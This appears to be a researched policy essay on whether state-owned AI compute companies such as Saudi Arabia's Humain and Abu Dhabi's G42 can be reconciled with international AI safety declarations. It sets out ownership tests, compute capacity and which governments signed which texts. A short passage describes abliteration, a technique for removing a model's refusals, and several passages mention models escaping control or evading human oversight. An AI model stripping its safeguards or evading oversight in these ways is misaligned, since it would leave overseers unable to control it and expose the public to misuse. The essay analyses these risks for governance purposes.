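# Can state-owned AI compute companies be reconciled with global safety governance?

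## State-backed AI companies and safety agreements: the background

On 9 November 2026, nine governments and a group of AI companies signed a declaration on the safety of advanced AI at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron in Paris. The signatories listed in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. They include no large state-owned compute company, meaning a company that a government owns or controls and has chosen to hold much of the country's computing power for AI. Humain, which Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched in 2025, is not on the list. Nor are the governments of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which have gone further than most in building such companies.

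Cohere, a Canadian AI model developer that signed in Paris, comes fairly close to being a state-owned compute company. Global News reported in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that Canada's federal government is investing $1.6 billion in it. But Cohere mainly makes models, and public funding is not the same as public control. TVC News reported that firms from the UAE were among those that made voluntary safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, so the absence of Gulf companies from one list does not prove that they refuse all such commitments.

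It is an open question whether a government can own an AI compute company and also keep to a safety agreement. A safety agreement here means any international text, binding or not, that calls on its signatories to limit, test, report on or supervise advanced AI. Such agreements became more urgent in 2026 because AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction) tried to hack businesses and governments and sometimes succeeded, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

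### Compute, training and use

Compute means the specialised chips that do the arithmetic of AI, together with the data centres and power that keep them running. A developer needs it first for training. The developer starts from a model whose parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) hold random values, feeds it text, and nudges the parameters so that the model predicts the text a little better each time. The total number of arithmetic operations that this takes is the training compute, which engineers count in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. A common rule of thumb for language models is

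training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For every parameter and every token, about two operations go into the prediction and four into working out the correction. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, needs no corrections, so it costs only about 2 × N operations for each token.

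Training a hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text would take about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. A single chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need more than 4,700 years to do this, and 30,000 such chips would need 58 days. After training, the same 30,000 chips could in principle produce 12 million tokens a second, enough to run 240,000 copies of the model at once at 50 tokens a second each. Real chips lose much of that capacity to moving data, but even a tenth of it would run 24,000 copies.

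The same hardware can both run AI models and train them, though very large training runs need faster links between chips than everyday use does. A government that buys 30,000 chips to run assistants for its ministries has therefore also bought a good part of what it would need to train a large model.

Most safety agreements focus on frontier models because new dangers are expected to appear there first. Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. However, a model keeps all its abilities after newer models surpass it.

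The work in a data centre involves an operator that runs the building, a tenant that rents chips in it, and a developer that makes the model. One company may fill all three roles, or companies in three countries may split them under three sets of laws.

### Why governments want compute of their own

Sovereign AI is a country's aim to run AI on infrastructure, data or models that it controls. Hardly any country controls all three. For example, a government may own the data centre but still depend on American chips and a foreign model.

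Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, set out much of the thinking behind state support for AI companies in a 2018 essay, "AI Nationalism". He predicted that machine learning would disrupt economies and militaries enough to force governments to act, and that they would support national champions, block foreign takeovers and compete for researchers. One of his examples was DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. He doubted that the sale had served British interests. Hogarth later chaired the taskforce that the British government set up in 2023 to examine the risks of advanced models.

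The phrase "sovereign AI" spread some years after the essay, with much help from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. In February 2024, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a gathering of government leaders in Dubai that every country needed to produce its own intelligence. Nvidia stood to gain from selling them chips, but governments also had their own reasons for wanting sovereign AI.

Security of supply is the most obvious reason for states to back their own AI compute companies. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, and a ministry that rents computing from a foreign company can lose access if that company's government decides to cut it off. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, expressed the worry more broadly when he told reporters, "We are not waiting for the future of AI to be decided somewhere else" (Global News). Few governments take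 this to mean working alone. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) announced a scheme for cooperation among "trusted partners".

A related concern is legal control of data. Even when health records or tax files are stored in a domestic data centre, foreign law can reach them if it applies to the company that runs the centre. American law, for instance, allows courts to order American cloud providers to hand over data they store abroad. State ownership of the operator removes, or at least reduces, this exposure.

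Income is another reason for states to back AI compute companies. The Gulf monarchies have capital and cheap energy, they want earnings that do not depend on oil, and foreign developers will pay to rent chips. The European Union has fewer of these advantages but has also put up public money. *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit* (Jackson, 2025) reported a plan with €20 billion for four "gigafactories", data centres where developers will train large models.

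The influence a country gains from hosting computing is harder to value in money. A country that hosts computing on which others depend can bargain over terms that a country with none would have to accept. This argument can support multinational projects as well as national companies. When the Paris Peace Forum (2025) presented a blueprint for multinational AI development by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and several research institutes, it cited states' sovereignty, competitiveness and security as reasons to pool their infrastructure, data and talent.

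These motives can lead governments to respond differently to a proposed safety agreement. A government that mainly wants rent may accept inspections if its tenants or chip suppliers insist on them. One that built a data centre to be free of foreign control has more reason to see foreign inspections as a form of that control.

### Three routes from state compute to risk

If a state-owned company trains a frontier model itself, it is both operator and developer, and it poses the same dangers as any frontier developer. The model may help someone attack a network or make a weapon, or it may escape its developer's control, possibly before release. Existing safety texts suit this case best because most of their specific duties fall on developers. In Paris, developers committed to disclose the known risks of their models, support independent evaluation where appropriate, and build mechanisms for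 shutting models down, including during training. A state-owned developer could sign those clauses as they stand. Supervision would be awkward, because the declaration relies on "competent national authorities", and the authority and the company would belong to the same government.

Far more often, a state-owned company will probably rent its chips to someone else. It then knows who pays, how many chips the customer uses, how much power they draw and for how long, but it may not know what the customer is training. A developer that wanted to avoid strict testing rules at home could move the work to a foreign provider that asks few questions. The customer also faces a risk, because its finished model is stored on machines in the host's building. Anyone who copies the parameters has the model, without the customer's monitoring and without having paid for the training.

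The company may also run models that other developers have openly published. Anyone can download the parameters of such a model and, with enough chips, run it at scale. The original developer will usually not know and cannot switch it off. Users can also remove a model's trained refusals of dangerous requests, for example by abliteration, a technique that finds the pattern of internal activity behind refusals and suppresses it. The best published models have tended to trail the best closed ones, which limits the danger somewhat. But a government running tens of thousands of copies of last year's model with the refusals removed would still be a serious danger.

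In the Paris declaration, developers promised shutdown mechanisms for operations "within their control", which excludes a published model running on someone else's chips. They acknowledged the risk of abliteration and the importance of addressing it, but did not agree on a remedy. In practice the operator is best placed to stop the model, yet the text as Government.nl published it contains no specific duty for operators. On a generous reading, its general principle of responsibility for "all actors in the AI ecosystem", each according to its role, would cover a data-centre company, but nobody has written down what that role requires.

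### What "reconciled" would mean

State-owned compute is reconciled with a safety agreement when four conditions are met, any of which can fail while the others hold. The owner state, meaning the government behind the company, must have accepted the rules (acceptance). The rules must apply to what the company actually does (reach). The government must have reason to comply (incentive), and other parties must be able to check that it complies (verification).

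A government's acceptance of AI safety agreements has to be judged one agreement at a time. Britain declined to sign the Paris summit statement of February 2025 but signed the declaration of November 2026, while China signed the first and not the second. The UAE did not sign the November declaration, but The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026) reports that it joined a separate French declaration on protecting children. A government can therefore sign several declarations without accepting anything that concerns its own data centres.

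A safety agreement can leave out some of a state-owned company's work even when the government signs it sincerely. The AI Action Summit (2025) statement opens with a note restricting it to civil applications of AI. A government could comply fully with that statement while its compute company trains models for the armed forces. Private companies also do military work, but a state-owned company's shareholder, the government, may also be its customer.

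Incentive is easier to see with a little algebra. Let C be what compliance costs the government, in lost revenue or slower progress, and B what it gains from compliance regardless of what anyone else does, such as fewer accidents at home. Let p be the chance that others detect a breach, and L what the government loses if they do. A government that weighs only these things will comply when

C < B + p × L

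If L is zero, because the text carries no penalty and nobody will object to a breach, the government keeps only the rules it would have followed anyway. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, made a similar criticism of the November declaration to Global News. He had no objection to its contents but expected it to fail without regulators to follow up. The inequality also shows that the conditions depend on one another, since even a ruinous penalty deters nobody when p is zero. They are still separate conditions, because a government may find a rule worth keeping for its own sake (B larger than C) but be unable to convince its rivals that it is complying.

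Verification can fail simply because an agreement sets nothing definite to check. At Seoul in 2024, governments and companies agreed that the following year's Paris summit would define red lines, meaning levels of risk that would require international action, but that summit, as TVC News put it, "went the other way". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the November 2026 signatories set no shared risk limits either. Even an inspector with full access to a state-owned data centre would therefore have no agreed limit against which to judge its models.

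Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the host's version, lists verification among the matters that need immediate results. The same sentence in Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) ends at risk management and leaves verification out. The Canadian text may just be an earlier draft that stayed online, so the difference is not good evidence of a dispute. In both versions, the signatories agreed to evaluate models and share findings, but no government agreed to let another count the chips in its data centres or see what they were running.

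## What makes a company a state-owned compute champion

No treaty defines a state-owned compute champion, and governments seldom formally designate one. The news site Semafor called Humain a "national champion" in 2025, and few people would dispute the label. Other companies are harder to classify. The backers of Abu Dhabi's G42 include a state fund, and its chairman belongs to the ruling family, but American investors may soon own most of the company. The Chinese state owns China Telecom, but private rivals own many of the country's chips.

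It helps to measure ownership, control and compute separately. Ownership is the government's share of a company's capital, traced through any funds and holding companies in between. Control is the power to make decisions such as whom the company rents chips to, how fast it builds and who runs it. Ownership usually brings control, but a government can get some control with very few shares. Since 2021, a Chinese state-backed entity has held 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and the right to appoint one of its three directors.

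A company's share of national compute is its AI computing capacity divided by the country's total. Without this measure, a state railway with a few racks of chips would count as a champion.

A company is a state-owned compute champion if the government owns most of it or controls it, and if it has a large share of the country's compute. There is no natural cut-off for "large", but a workable test is whether a safety agreement that left the company out would miss a big part of the country's AI.

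### A test from trade law

Trade negotiators have had to draw a similar line. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), a pact whose members include Japan, Canada, Australia and Britain, has a whole chapter on state-owned enterprises. According to Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text*, such an enterprise must mainly do commercial business, meaning that it seeks profit and sets its own prices and quantities. The government must also meet at least one of these tests:

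- it directly owns more than 50% of the share capital;
- it controls more than 50% of the votes through ownership interests;
- it can appoint a majority of the board.

Saudi Arabia is not a member, so applying the tests to Humain is only an exercise. Humain fails the share-capital test on a strict reading of "directly", because the kingdom itself holds no shares. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the sovereign wealth fund that launched Humain, holds 51%, and the state oil company Aramco holds 49% through a subsidiary. Humain passes the voting test, because a state can control votes through ownership interests in a chain of companies.

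The company very probably meets the test for board appointments too. The National reported that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs it. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said in an interview with Martin (2026), in *The ‘Switzerland’ of AI*, "If I get asked by His Royal Highness to accelerate, I will absolutely accelerate."

A determined government could restructure its company so that it no longer met this definition. An opinion article in Caixin Global (2020) noted that American trade agreements commonly use a broader notion of ownership and control, while the CPTPP lists three specific situations. Its author thought that further reform of Chinese state companies in competitive sectors could sharply reduce the number that met the definition. For a compute company, the government would have to sell shares until it held no more than half the capital and votes, and let private investors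 appoint most of the board. Ministers might still influence the company's decisions through loans, land, electricity or informal requests.

The chapter's exemptions would exclude more companies. Sovereign wealth funds that only manage investments are exempt from most of the rules, as are the special-purpose vehicles they wholly own. Humain probably could not use that exemption, because it runs data centres and has a second shareholder. But a company is also exempt from most of the chapter if its commercial revenue fell below a threshold in any one of the last three financial years. The threshold started at 200 million special drawing rights, the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, or very roughly $280 million. A company founded in May 2025 would probably be exempt on that ground for its first few years, when it buys its chips.

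The main rules also exclude services supplied in the exercise of governmental authority, so a data centre that worked only for the security services might not count at all. These exclusions fit the chapter's purpose, which Global Affairs Canada's *What does the CPTPP mean for state-owned enterprises?* gives as stopping governments from distorting trade or hindering investment. A company with little revenue, or one that serves only its own government, distorts trade very little, but it could still train a dangerous model.

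The chapter's disclosure rules are more useful. If another member asks, and explains how the company may be affecting trade or investment, a government must report its shares and votes in the company, any special rights attached to them, the titles of officials on the board, and three years of revenue and assets. Those answers would largely settle who owns and controls the company. But the list doesn't cover chips, power or tenants, so it would not help anyone work out the company's share of national compute.

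### Humain's owners and lenders

Zawya's *PIF and Aramco agree for Aramco to acquire a significant minority stake* reported in October 2025 that the PIF had moved an existing state AI company, SCAI, into Humain. That month, the fund and Aramco signed a non-binding agreement to pool their AI assets in Humain, and they completed the deal on 1 November 2026. Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, plus AI, computing and digital assets, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain*.

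A sale of 49% sounds like a step towards private ownership, but the buyer belongs to the state too. The Saudi government and the PIF together hold about 97% of Aramco. Counting the PIF as wholly state-owned, the state's share of Humain is now

0.51 + 0.49 × 0.97 ≈ 0.985

so the sale of nearly half the company moved about 1.5% of it into private hands. Aramco will also be a customer, since it plans to use Humain's services across its own operations, as EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026) reported.

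Humain does want private money. Amin told Martin that he aimed to raise 30% of the company's funding from shareholders and 70% from outsiders, and that the American investment firm Blackstone had committed $3 billion. According to EnterpriseAM, Humain's method is to sign up customers first and then use their contracts to attract loans and outside equity. One planned fund would raise an initial $2.5 billion for data centres, and another would pay for chips and other equipment.

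Most of this would not change the state's control. Lenders can attach conditions to their money, but they do not get votes. A stock-market listing would matter more. Hancock (2026) reported in *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment* that Amin aims to list Humain in Riyadh and New York by 2029. If Humain sold new shares amounting to 20% of the enlarged company, the PIF's stake would fall from 51% to 40.8%. The fund would lose its majority, but it and Aramco would together still hold 80%. Kurt Davis Jr of Alvarez & Marsal, an adviser Hancock interviewed, expected a listing to bring audited disclosure. Outsiders might learn more about Humain's tenants from a New York prospectus than from any safety agreement signed so far.

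### Announced, financed and running capacity

Humain aims to have about 3 gigawatts (GW) of data-centre capacity by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034, The National reported. The 2030 target has grown since 2025, when Amin spoke of 1.9 GW by 2030 and 6.6 GW by 2034, at a cost of about $77 billion, according to EnterpriseAM. In October 2026 he told EnterpriseAM that he was aiming for 1.7 GW in 2027 alone. That would be more than three and a half times the total capacity of all data centres in Saudi Arabia in the first quarter of 2026, which Hancock, citing official Saudi data, put at 467 megawatts (MW).

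Humain's progress so far gives reason to discount its targets. Bloomberg Law's *Saudi’s Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025) reported that sites in Riyadh and Dammam would open in the second quarter of 2026, each with up to 100 MW at first. Humain has since switched on several systems, but the announcements do not show that either site reached 100 MW. MEED Projects' *Humain* lists a $47.9 billion, 6 GW campus east of Riyadh with zero progress as of May 2026.

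The most detailed plan so far, which Humain and Nvidia announced in October 2026, is much smaller, at up to 84 MW, or about 27,000 chips. It starts with 14 MW (about 6,000 chips) for Humain's own cloud customers in the last quarter of 2026. Another 70 MW (about 21,000 newer chips) should follow from mid-2027, subject to final agreements. An unnamed American client would take 50 MW of that, which is 60% of the whole plan and perhaps 15,000 chips. Humain would be renting this capacity to the client, so a government negotiating with Riyadh over those chips would in effect be negotiating over an American company's work.

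The number of chips a megawatt can run depends on the type of chip. The plan allows about 2.3 kilowatts for each older chip and 3.3 for each newer one, including a share of the power for the equipment around it. At the higher figure, 3 GW would run about 900,000 chips.

Financed capacity is smaller still. According to ITWeb's *HUMAIN and Infra Announce AI and Digital Financing Framework Agreement* (2026), Humain and its lender, a state fund called the National Infrastructure Fund (Infra), announced non-binding terms in January 2026 of up to $1.2 billion for up to 250 MW. By November they had signed for up to $667 million, Arab News reported. Up to SR1.1 billion ($293 million) of this will go towards chips drawing about 25 MW. The rest will pay for substations and grid connections able to serve up to 1 GW, not for 1 GW of computing. Some construction is also funded. EnterpriseAM reported that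 a 250 MW construction contract worth SR8.8 billion had moved to execution.

The project still needs a very large amount of funding. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI data centres, put the cost of the first 200 MW of a comparable project in Abu Dhabi at $7.6 billion, or $38 million per megawatt. At that price, 3 GW would cost about $114 billion, and Aramco's cash would pay for less than 70 MW. Amin's figure was $11 million to $12 million per megawatt, but that seems to cover the buildings and not the chips.

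Humain has not published a figure for its running capacity, though it clearly has some. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* described an Nvidia-based cloud already serving Saudi government bodies and companies. At the end of August, AMD, Cisco and Humain announced that a system with AMD chips was running, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (2026). Humain and the American chip company Groq have hosted a large cluster for running models since 2025. Amin told Martin that customers buy all of Humain's capacity before it goes live, which shows strong demand but not how much capacity Humain has.

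In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, which Elon Musk's xAI built in Memphis, as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 MW. Humain's entire October plan with Nvidia amounts to about an eleventh of that capacity, and the 2030 target is a little more than three times that capacity.

Humain therefore meets the ownership and control criteria, and will meet the compute criterion if it builds even a fraction of what it plans. Whether it already holds most of the AI compute in Saudi Arabia is not publicly known, because neither the company nor the government publishes the figures.

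### The building, the cloud and the chips

The owner of a compute company does not necessarily control its machines. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) divides a country's control over compute into three levels: how much AI compute is on its territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies whose chips the data centres use. The study covers nine large public cloud providers that together hold about 70% of the world market.

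A country can do well at one level and badly at the next. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reported that the researchers found AI chips in 132 of these providers' cloud regions (clusters of linked data centres) across 33 countries. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries also had domestic companies running the regions. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a chart based on the Oxford work, shows only the United States and China with domestic chip suppliers.

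The nine providers in the census were American, Chinese and European, so no Gulf country could have counted as sovereign at the level of data-centre ownership. The sample left out Humain and G42, as well as China's state telecom operators; its Chinese companies were Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. The three levels are more useful here than the ranking.

Several companies would share control of the computing at Humain's planned campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast. DataVolt, a digital-infrastructure company developing the campus with Humain, will own and operate the site, EnterpriseAM reported. Nebius, a cloud company based in the Netherlands, has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW. It would install Nvidia hardware and rent it to customers around the world, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*. DataVolt could cut the power but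 might not know what the chips were being used for. Nebius would know which customer was using them, and Nvidia would decide what to supply next. If a customer trained a dangerous model there, it is not obvious which of these companies Riyadh would have to instruct.

Humain has tried to avoid depending on Nvidia alone. Kahn (2025) reported a $10 billion deal with AMD for 500 MW over five years, a partnership with Qualcomm for 200 MW, and another with Groq. But all four suppliers are American, so Humain still needs US export approval for its most advanced chips. Brookings (2026) found choke points at every layer from minerals and energy to models, and recommended "managed interdependence", which means choosing dependencies carefully instead of trying to eliminate them. Stanford HAI, a research institute, surveyed the "sovereignty" products that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI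 sell. It concluded that these products increase domestic control, but often by rearranging a country's dependencies.

### Harder cases

G42 is the nearest equivalent to Humain, but its ownership is a poor guide to how much control the state has over it. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, backs it, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in 2024. G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. Hancock cited a Bloomberg report that G42's executives had held preliminary talks with American companies about selling a majority stake, partly to secure access to chips. After such a sale, G42 might not meet the CPTPP's capital and voting tests for a state-owned enterprise, but Sheikh Tahnoon would almost certainly keep some influence over a company that gets its land, power and permits from his family's government.

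G42 is building Stargate UAE, a planned 1 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi, for OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle to operate. Based on construction visible in November 2025, Epoch AI projected that 200 MW would be running by December 2026, with computing power equal to about 253,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Even half that computing power would be more than Humain's whole October plan with Nvidia would provide.

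MGX, an investment company that Mubadala and G42 founded in 2024, does not fit the definition. It owns shares in OpenAI and other developers but does not run a large compute business of its own. It is still relevant because it is a partner in a planned 1.4 GW campus near Paris, which means a state can also own compute under another government's jurisdiction.

In China the state owns much of the infrastructure, while private companies make most of the best-known models. China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom are state companies that run large AI data centres, and China Telecom also trains its own models, partly on Chinese chips. All three meet the control test. The three together might meet the compute test, but none clearly does alone, because Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Huawei are also very large operators. An agreement that covered only state-owned companies would leave out DeepSeek,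 which grew out of a private hedge fund and whose models are better known abroad than any state company's.

Sberbank narrowly passes the ownership test because the Russian state holds 50% plus one share. It develops the GigaChat models, runs supercomputers and owns a good deal of the country's AI hardware, though reliable figures are scarce. Because Sberbank is mainly a bank, its accounts are a poor guide to its compute.

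In India, private cloud companies own the chips, and the government's IndiaAI Mission pays up to 40% of the bill for approved users. By late 2025 the scheme offered more than 38,000 chips at an average of about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. The government has no majority stake in these companies, but it chooses who gets the subsidy and could attach safety conditions to it.

The European Union's planned gigafactories would be public-private ventures with around 100,000 advanced chips each. At the power draw per chip in Humain's plan, each site would need about 330 MW. Several governments and the EU may each own part of a site, so there may be no single "owner state".

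Mistral, the French developer, is a simpler case. It borrowed $830 million to install nearly 14,000 Nvidia chips south of Paris, according to 10fconsortium's *Sorting for Sovereignty*. The French government promotes the company, but private investors own most of it.

Britain's Sovereign AI Fund has up to £500 million and takes stakes in young companies without taking them over. The United States government acquired about 10% of the chip maker Intel in August 2025, without a board seat. It owns far more compute through its national laboratories. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, is linking up these laboratories to train scientific models. But the laboratories are not companies, and private American operators have much more capacity.

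| Company or programme | Owner | Operator | Tenant | Developer | Chip supplier | Champion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humain's own cloud | PIF 51%, Aramco 49% | Humain | Saudi ministries and companies, Adobe; later a US client | Humain and outside developers | Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm, Groq | Yes |
| Oxagon campus (planned) | DataVolt | DataVolt; Nebius for its cloud | Nebius and its customers | Nebius's customers | Nvidia | Unclear |
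| Stargate UAE | G42 | OpenAI, Oracle | OpenAI | OpenAI | Nvidia | G42: yes, on control |
| MGX | Mubadala, G42 | None | None | Holds shares in several | None | No |
| China's telecom operators | Chinese state | The operators | Public bodies, companies | The operators and their clients | Huawei and others | As a group, perhaps |
| DeepSeek | Private | DeepSeek | DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Nvidia, Huawei | No |
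| Sberbank | Russian state, 50% plus one share | Sberbank | Sberbank, its clients | Sberbank | Nvidia for its older machines | Probably |
| IndiaAI | Private cloud companies | The same companies | Start-ups, universities | The tenants | Mostly Nvidia | No |
| EU gigafactories (planned) | Public-private groups | Varies by site | European developers, researchers | The tenants | Varies by site | Too early to tell |
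| Mistral | Mostly private investors | Mistral | Mistral, its clients | Mistral | Nvidia | No |
| UK Sovereign AI Fund | British state | None | None | Companies it invests in | None | No |
| Genesis Mission | US state | National laboratories | Researchers | Laboratories and partner companies | Nvidia, AMD, Intel | No |

### How close their own models are to the frontier

None of the state-owned companies here has published a model that leads the field. Amin told Martin that he did not think anybody in the Middle East had built a state-of-the-art frontier model. Humain used about 4,000 chips for Allam, its Arabic-language model, and Amin contrasted this with the hundreds of thousands at OpenAI. He attributed the gap in models to a shortage of compute and experienced researchers.

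A comparison of two models suggests that a government that buys chips also needs people who know how to use them well. In 2023 Abu Dhabi's state-run Technology Innovation Institute published Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens of text. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens but uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek used slightly less compute, on about 2,000 chips, and got a far better model, close to the leading closed models of the time on many tests. Part of the difference is that methods had improved in the fifteen months between the two releases.

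Compute still limits what a company can train. The hypothetical training run of 6 × 10²⁵ operations would take 4,000 chips well over a year. Humain's planned 27,000 chips could finish it in about two months, or sooner if the newer ones perform as Nvidia expects, but most of the 27,000 are already intended for a tenant.

In the meantime, these companies can use other developers' models. Humain has partnerships with the American developer Reflection AI and with Mistral, and Amin wants it to be a "Switzerland for open models", a neutral marketplace for openly published models. Martin also noted a Bloomberg report that Humain had built an AI platform on M3, an open model from the Chinese company MiniMax. In 2025, G42 helped build the K2 Think model on top of one from Alibaba.

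Amin said that open models were "absolutely reaching frontier levels". He has an interest in saying so, and open models still score lower than the best closed ones. In late September 2026 Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 led the combined index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis with 58 points. Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the highest score among open models. Points on an index do not translate directly into time, but Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. If the lag is still similar, Humain could be running models that match today's best by next spring without having trained them.

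## Which governments have signed which agreements

Acceptance is the easiest of the four conditions to check, because governments usually publish a list of signatories. State ownership of compute doesn't reliably predict whether a government signs. The UAE has signed texts at four of the five AI meetings since 2023 that produced a general declaration. It also joined a call in September 2026 for an international body that could verify compliance. Saudi Arabia signed at the first two meetings, both before it founded Humain, but its name is missing from at least three of the four later texts. Qatar, whose sovereign wealth fund set up an AI company called Qai in December 2025, has no confirmed signature on any of them.

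| Government | Bletchley, Nov 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, Feb 2025 | New Delhi, Feb 2026 | Call for Control, Sept 2026 | Paris, Nov 2026 | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Yes | Ministers' text | No | Unconfirmed | No | No | No |
| UAE | Yes | Ministers' text | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Qatar | No | No | No | Unconfirmed | No | No | No |
| China | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
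| Russia | No | No | No | Unconfirmed | No | No | No |
| India | Yes | Ministers' text | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| France | Yes | Both texts | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Through the EU |
| UK | Yes | Both texts | No | Yes | No | Yes | Signed 2024 |
| US | Yes | Both texts | No | Yes | No | No | Signed 2024 |

The entries for September and November 2026 list the signatories as of 21 September and 10 November. Both texts are still open, so other governments may have joined since. Press reports from New Delhi do not name Saudi Arabia, Qatar or Russia, but any of them may be on the Indian government's full list.

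### What the texts ask for

Only the Council of Europe convention is a treaty. The others are political declarations, which create no legal duties, so a government that ignores one risks little more than embarrassment. What governments agree to still varies a good deal between declarations, and the verbs are a fair guide to it. Governments that "recognise" a risk have agreed on a description of it. Governments that "call for" a measure are asking for it to be taken, often by others. Only governments that "commit" to a measure have said they will take it themselves.

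At the summit Britain held in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. It says that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that their developers have a particularly strong responsibility to test them. The signatories resolved to study the risks together and to keep meeting. The declaration mostly recognises risks and does not require any government to limit anything.

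Governments signed two main texts at the Seoul summit. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, and at the same session they agreed to link their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test models. The UK government said the institutes would share information about models' capabilities and risks and monitor specific safety incidents. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. It described capabilities that could pose severe risks, such as helping someone make a chemical or biological weapon or evading human oversight. The ministers planned to set thresholds for these capabilities, but the Paris summit of February 2025 did not set them.

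The Paris summit's statement made safety one priority among many. Reuters' *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* reported that the priorities included making AI open, inclusive, ethical, safe and "sustainable for people and the planet". Élysée's *AI Action Summit Declaration* lists 58 states as signatories, along with international organisations, research institutes, campaign groups and one AI company, Hugging Face.

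The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 is broader still. Its seven pillars include economic growth, AI for science, energy-efficient systems and "secure and trusted AI". The National reported that participants committed to promoting "voluntary, non-binding frameworks", so the declaration has no legal force and recommends that later agreements have none either. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) found the declaration's operational details thin and noted that it called for equitable AI but sidestepped the concentration of computing power in a few countries and companies. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that people had urgently discussed loss of control and national security risks in the corridors, but these "didn't make it to the official outcome".

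Seven months later, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a very different text. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) fits on a page. It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before they deploy a model, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026).

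The last request is worded cautiously, and a government that endorses it agrees only to explore an institution, not to create one or let it in. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that the call sets no thresholds and creates neither a UN agency nor a compulsory testing regime. But it is the only one of these declarations that asks for an international body to make verification possible. The UAE, an owner state with one of the largest data-centre programmes outside the United States and China, endorsed it. Its foreign minister, Sheikh Abdullah bin Zayed, a brother of G42's chairman, signed for the country.

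The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 European states, separate from the EU. Its convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024, and nine states and the EU signed on the first day. Parties must ensure that AI systems used by public authorities, or by private actors working for them, are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For other companies, each party can either apply the treaty's obligations or take other suitable measures.

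The convention binds a state only after that state ratifies it, and it needs five ratifications to enter into force. It excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It sets no limit on the size or capability of a model, so a data centre could train a very dangerous system without breaching it, as long as nobody's rights were violated in the process. The convention is the only agreement here that can be legally binding, but it is less demanding on frontier risk than several of the non-binding ones.

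### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

In the November declaration, governments promise less than developers do. Together with researchers and developers, they commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. According to the text Government.nl published, the framework focuses particularly on cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control. They agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository for them. They only "recognize the need" for laws that determine who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

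The only specific measure that governments promise on their own is a secure channel for whistleblowers to raise concerns about systemic risks. Where the state owns the compute company, an engineer there who used the channel would be reporting one part of the government to another. The channel would be most useful if it were run by an office independent of the ministry or fund that owns the company, but the declaration has no such provision.

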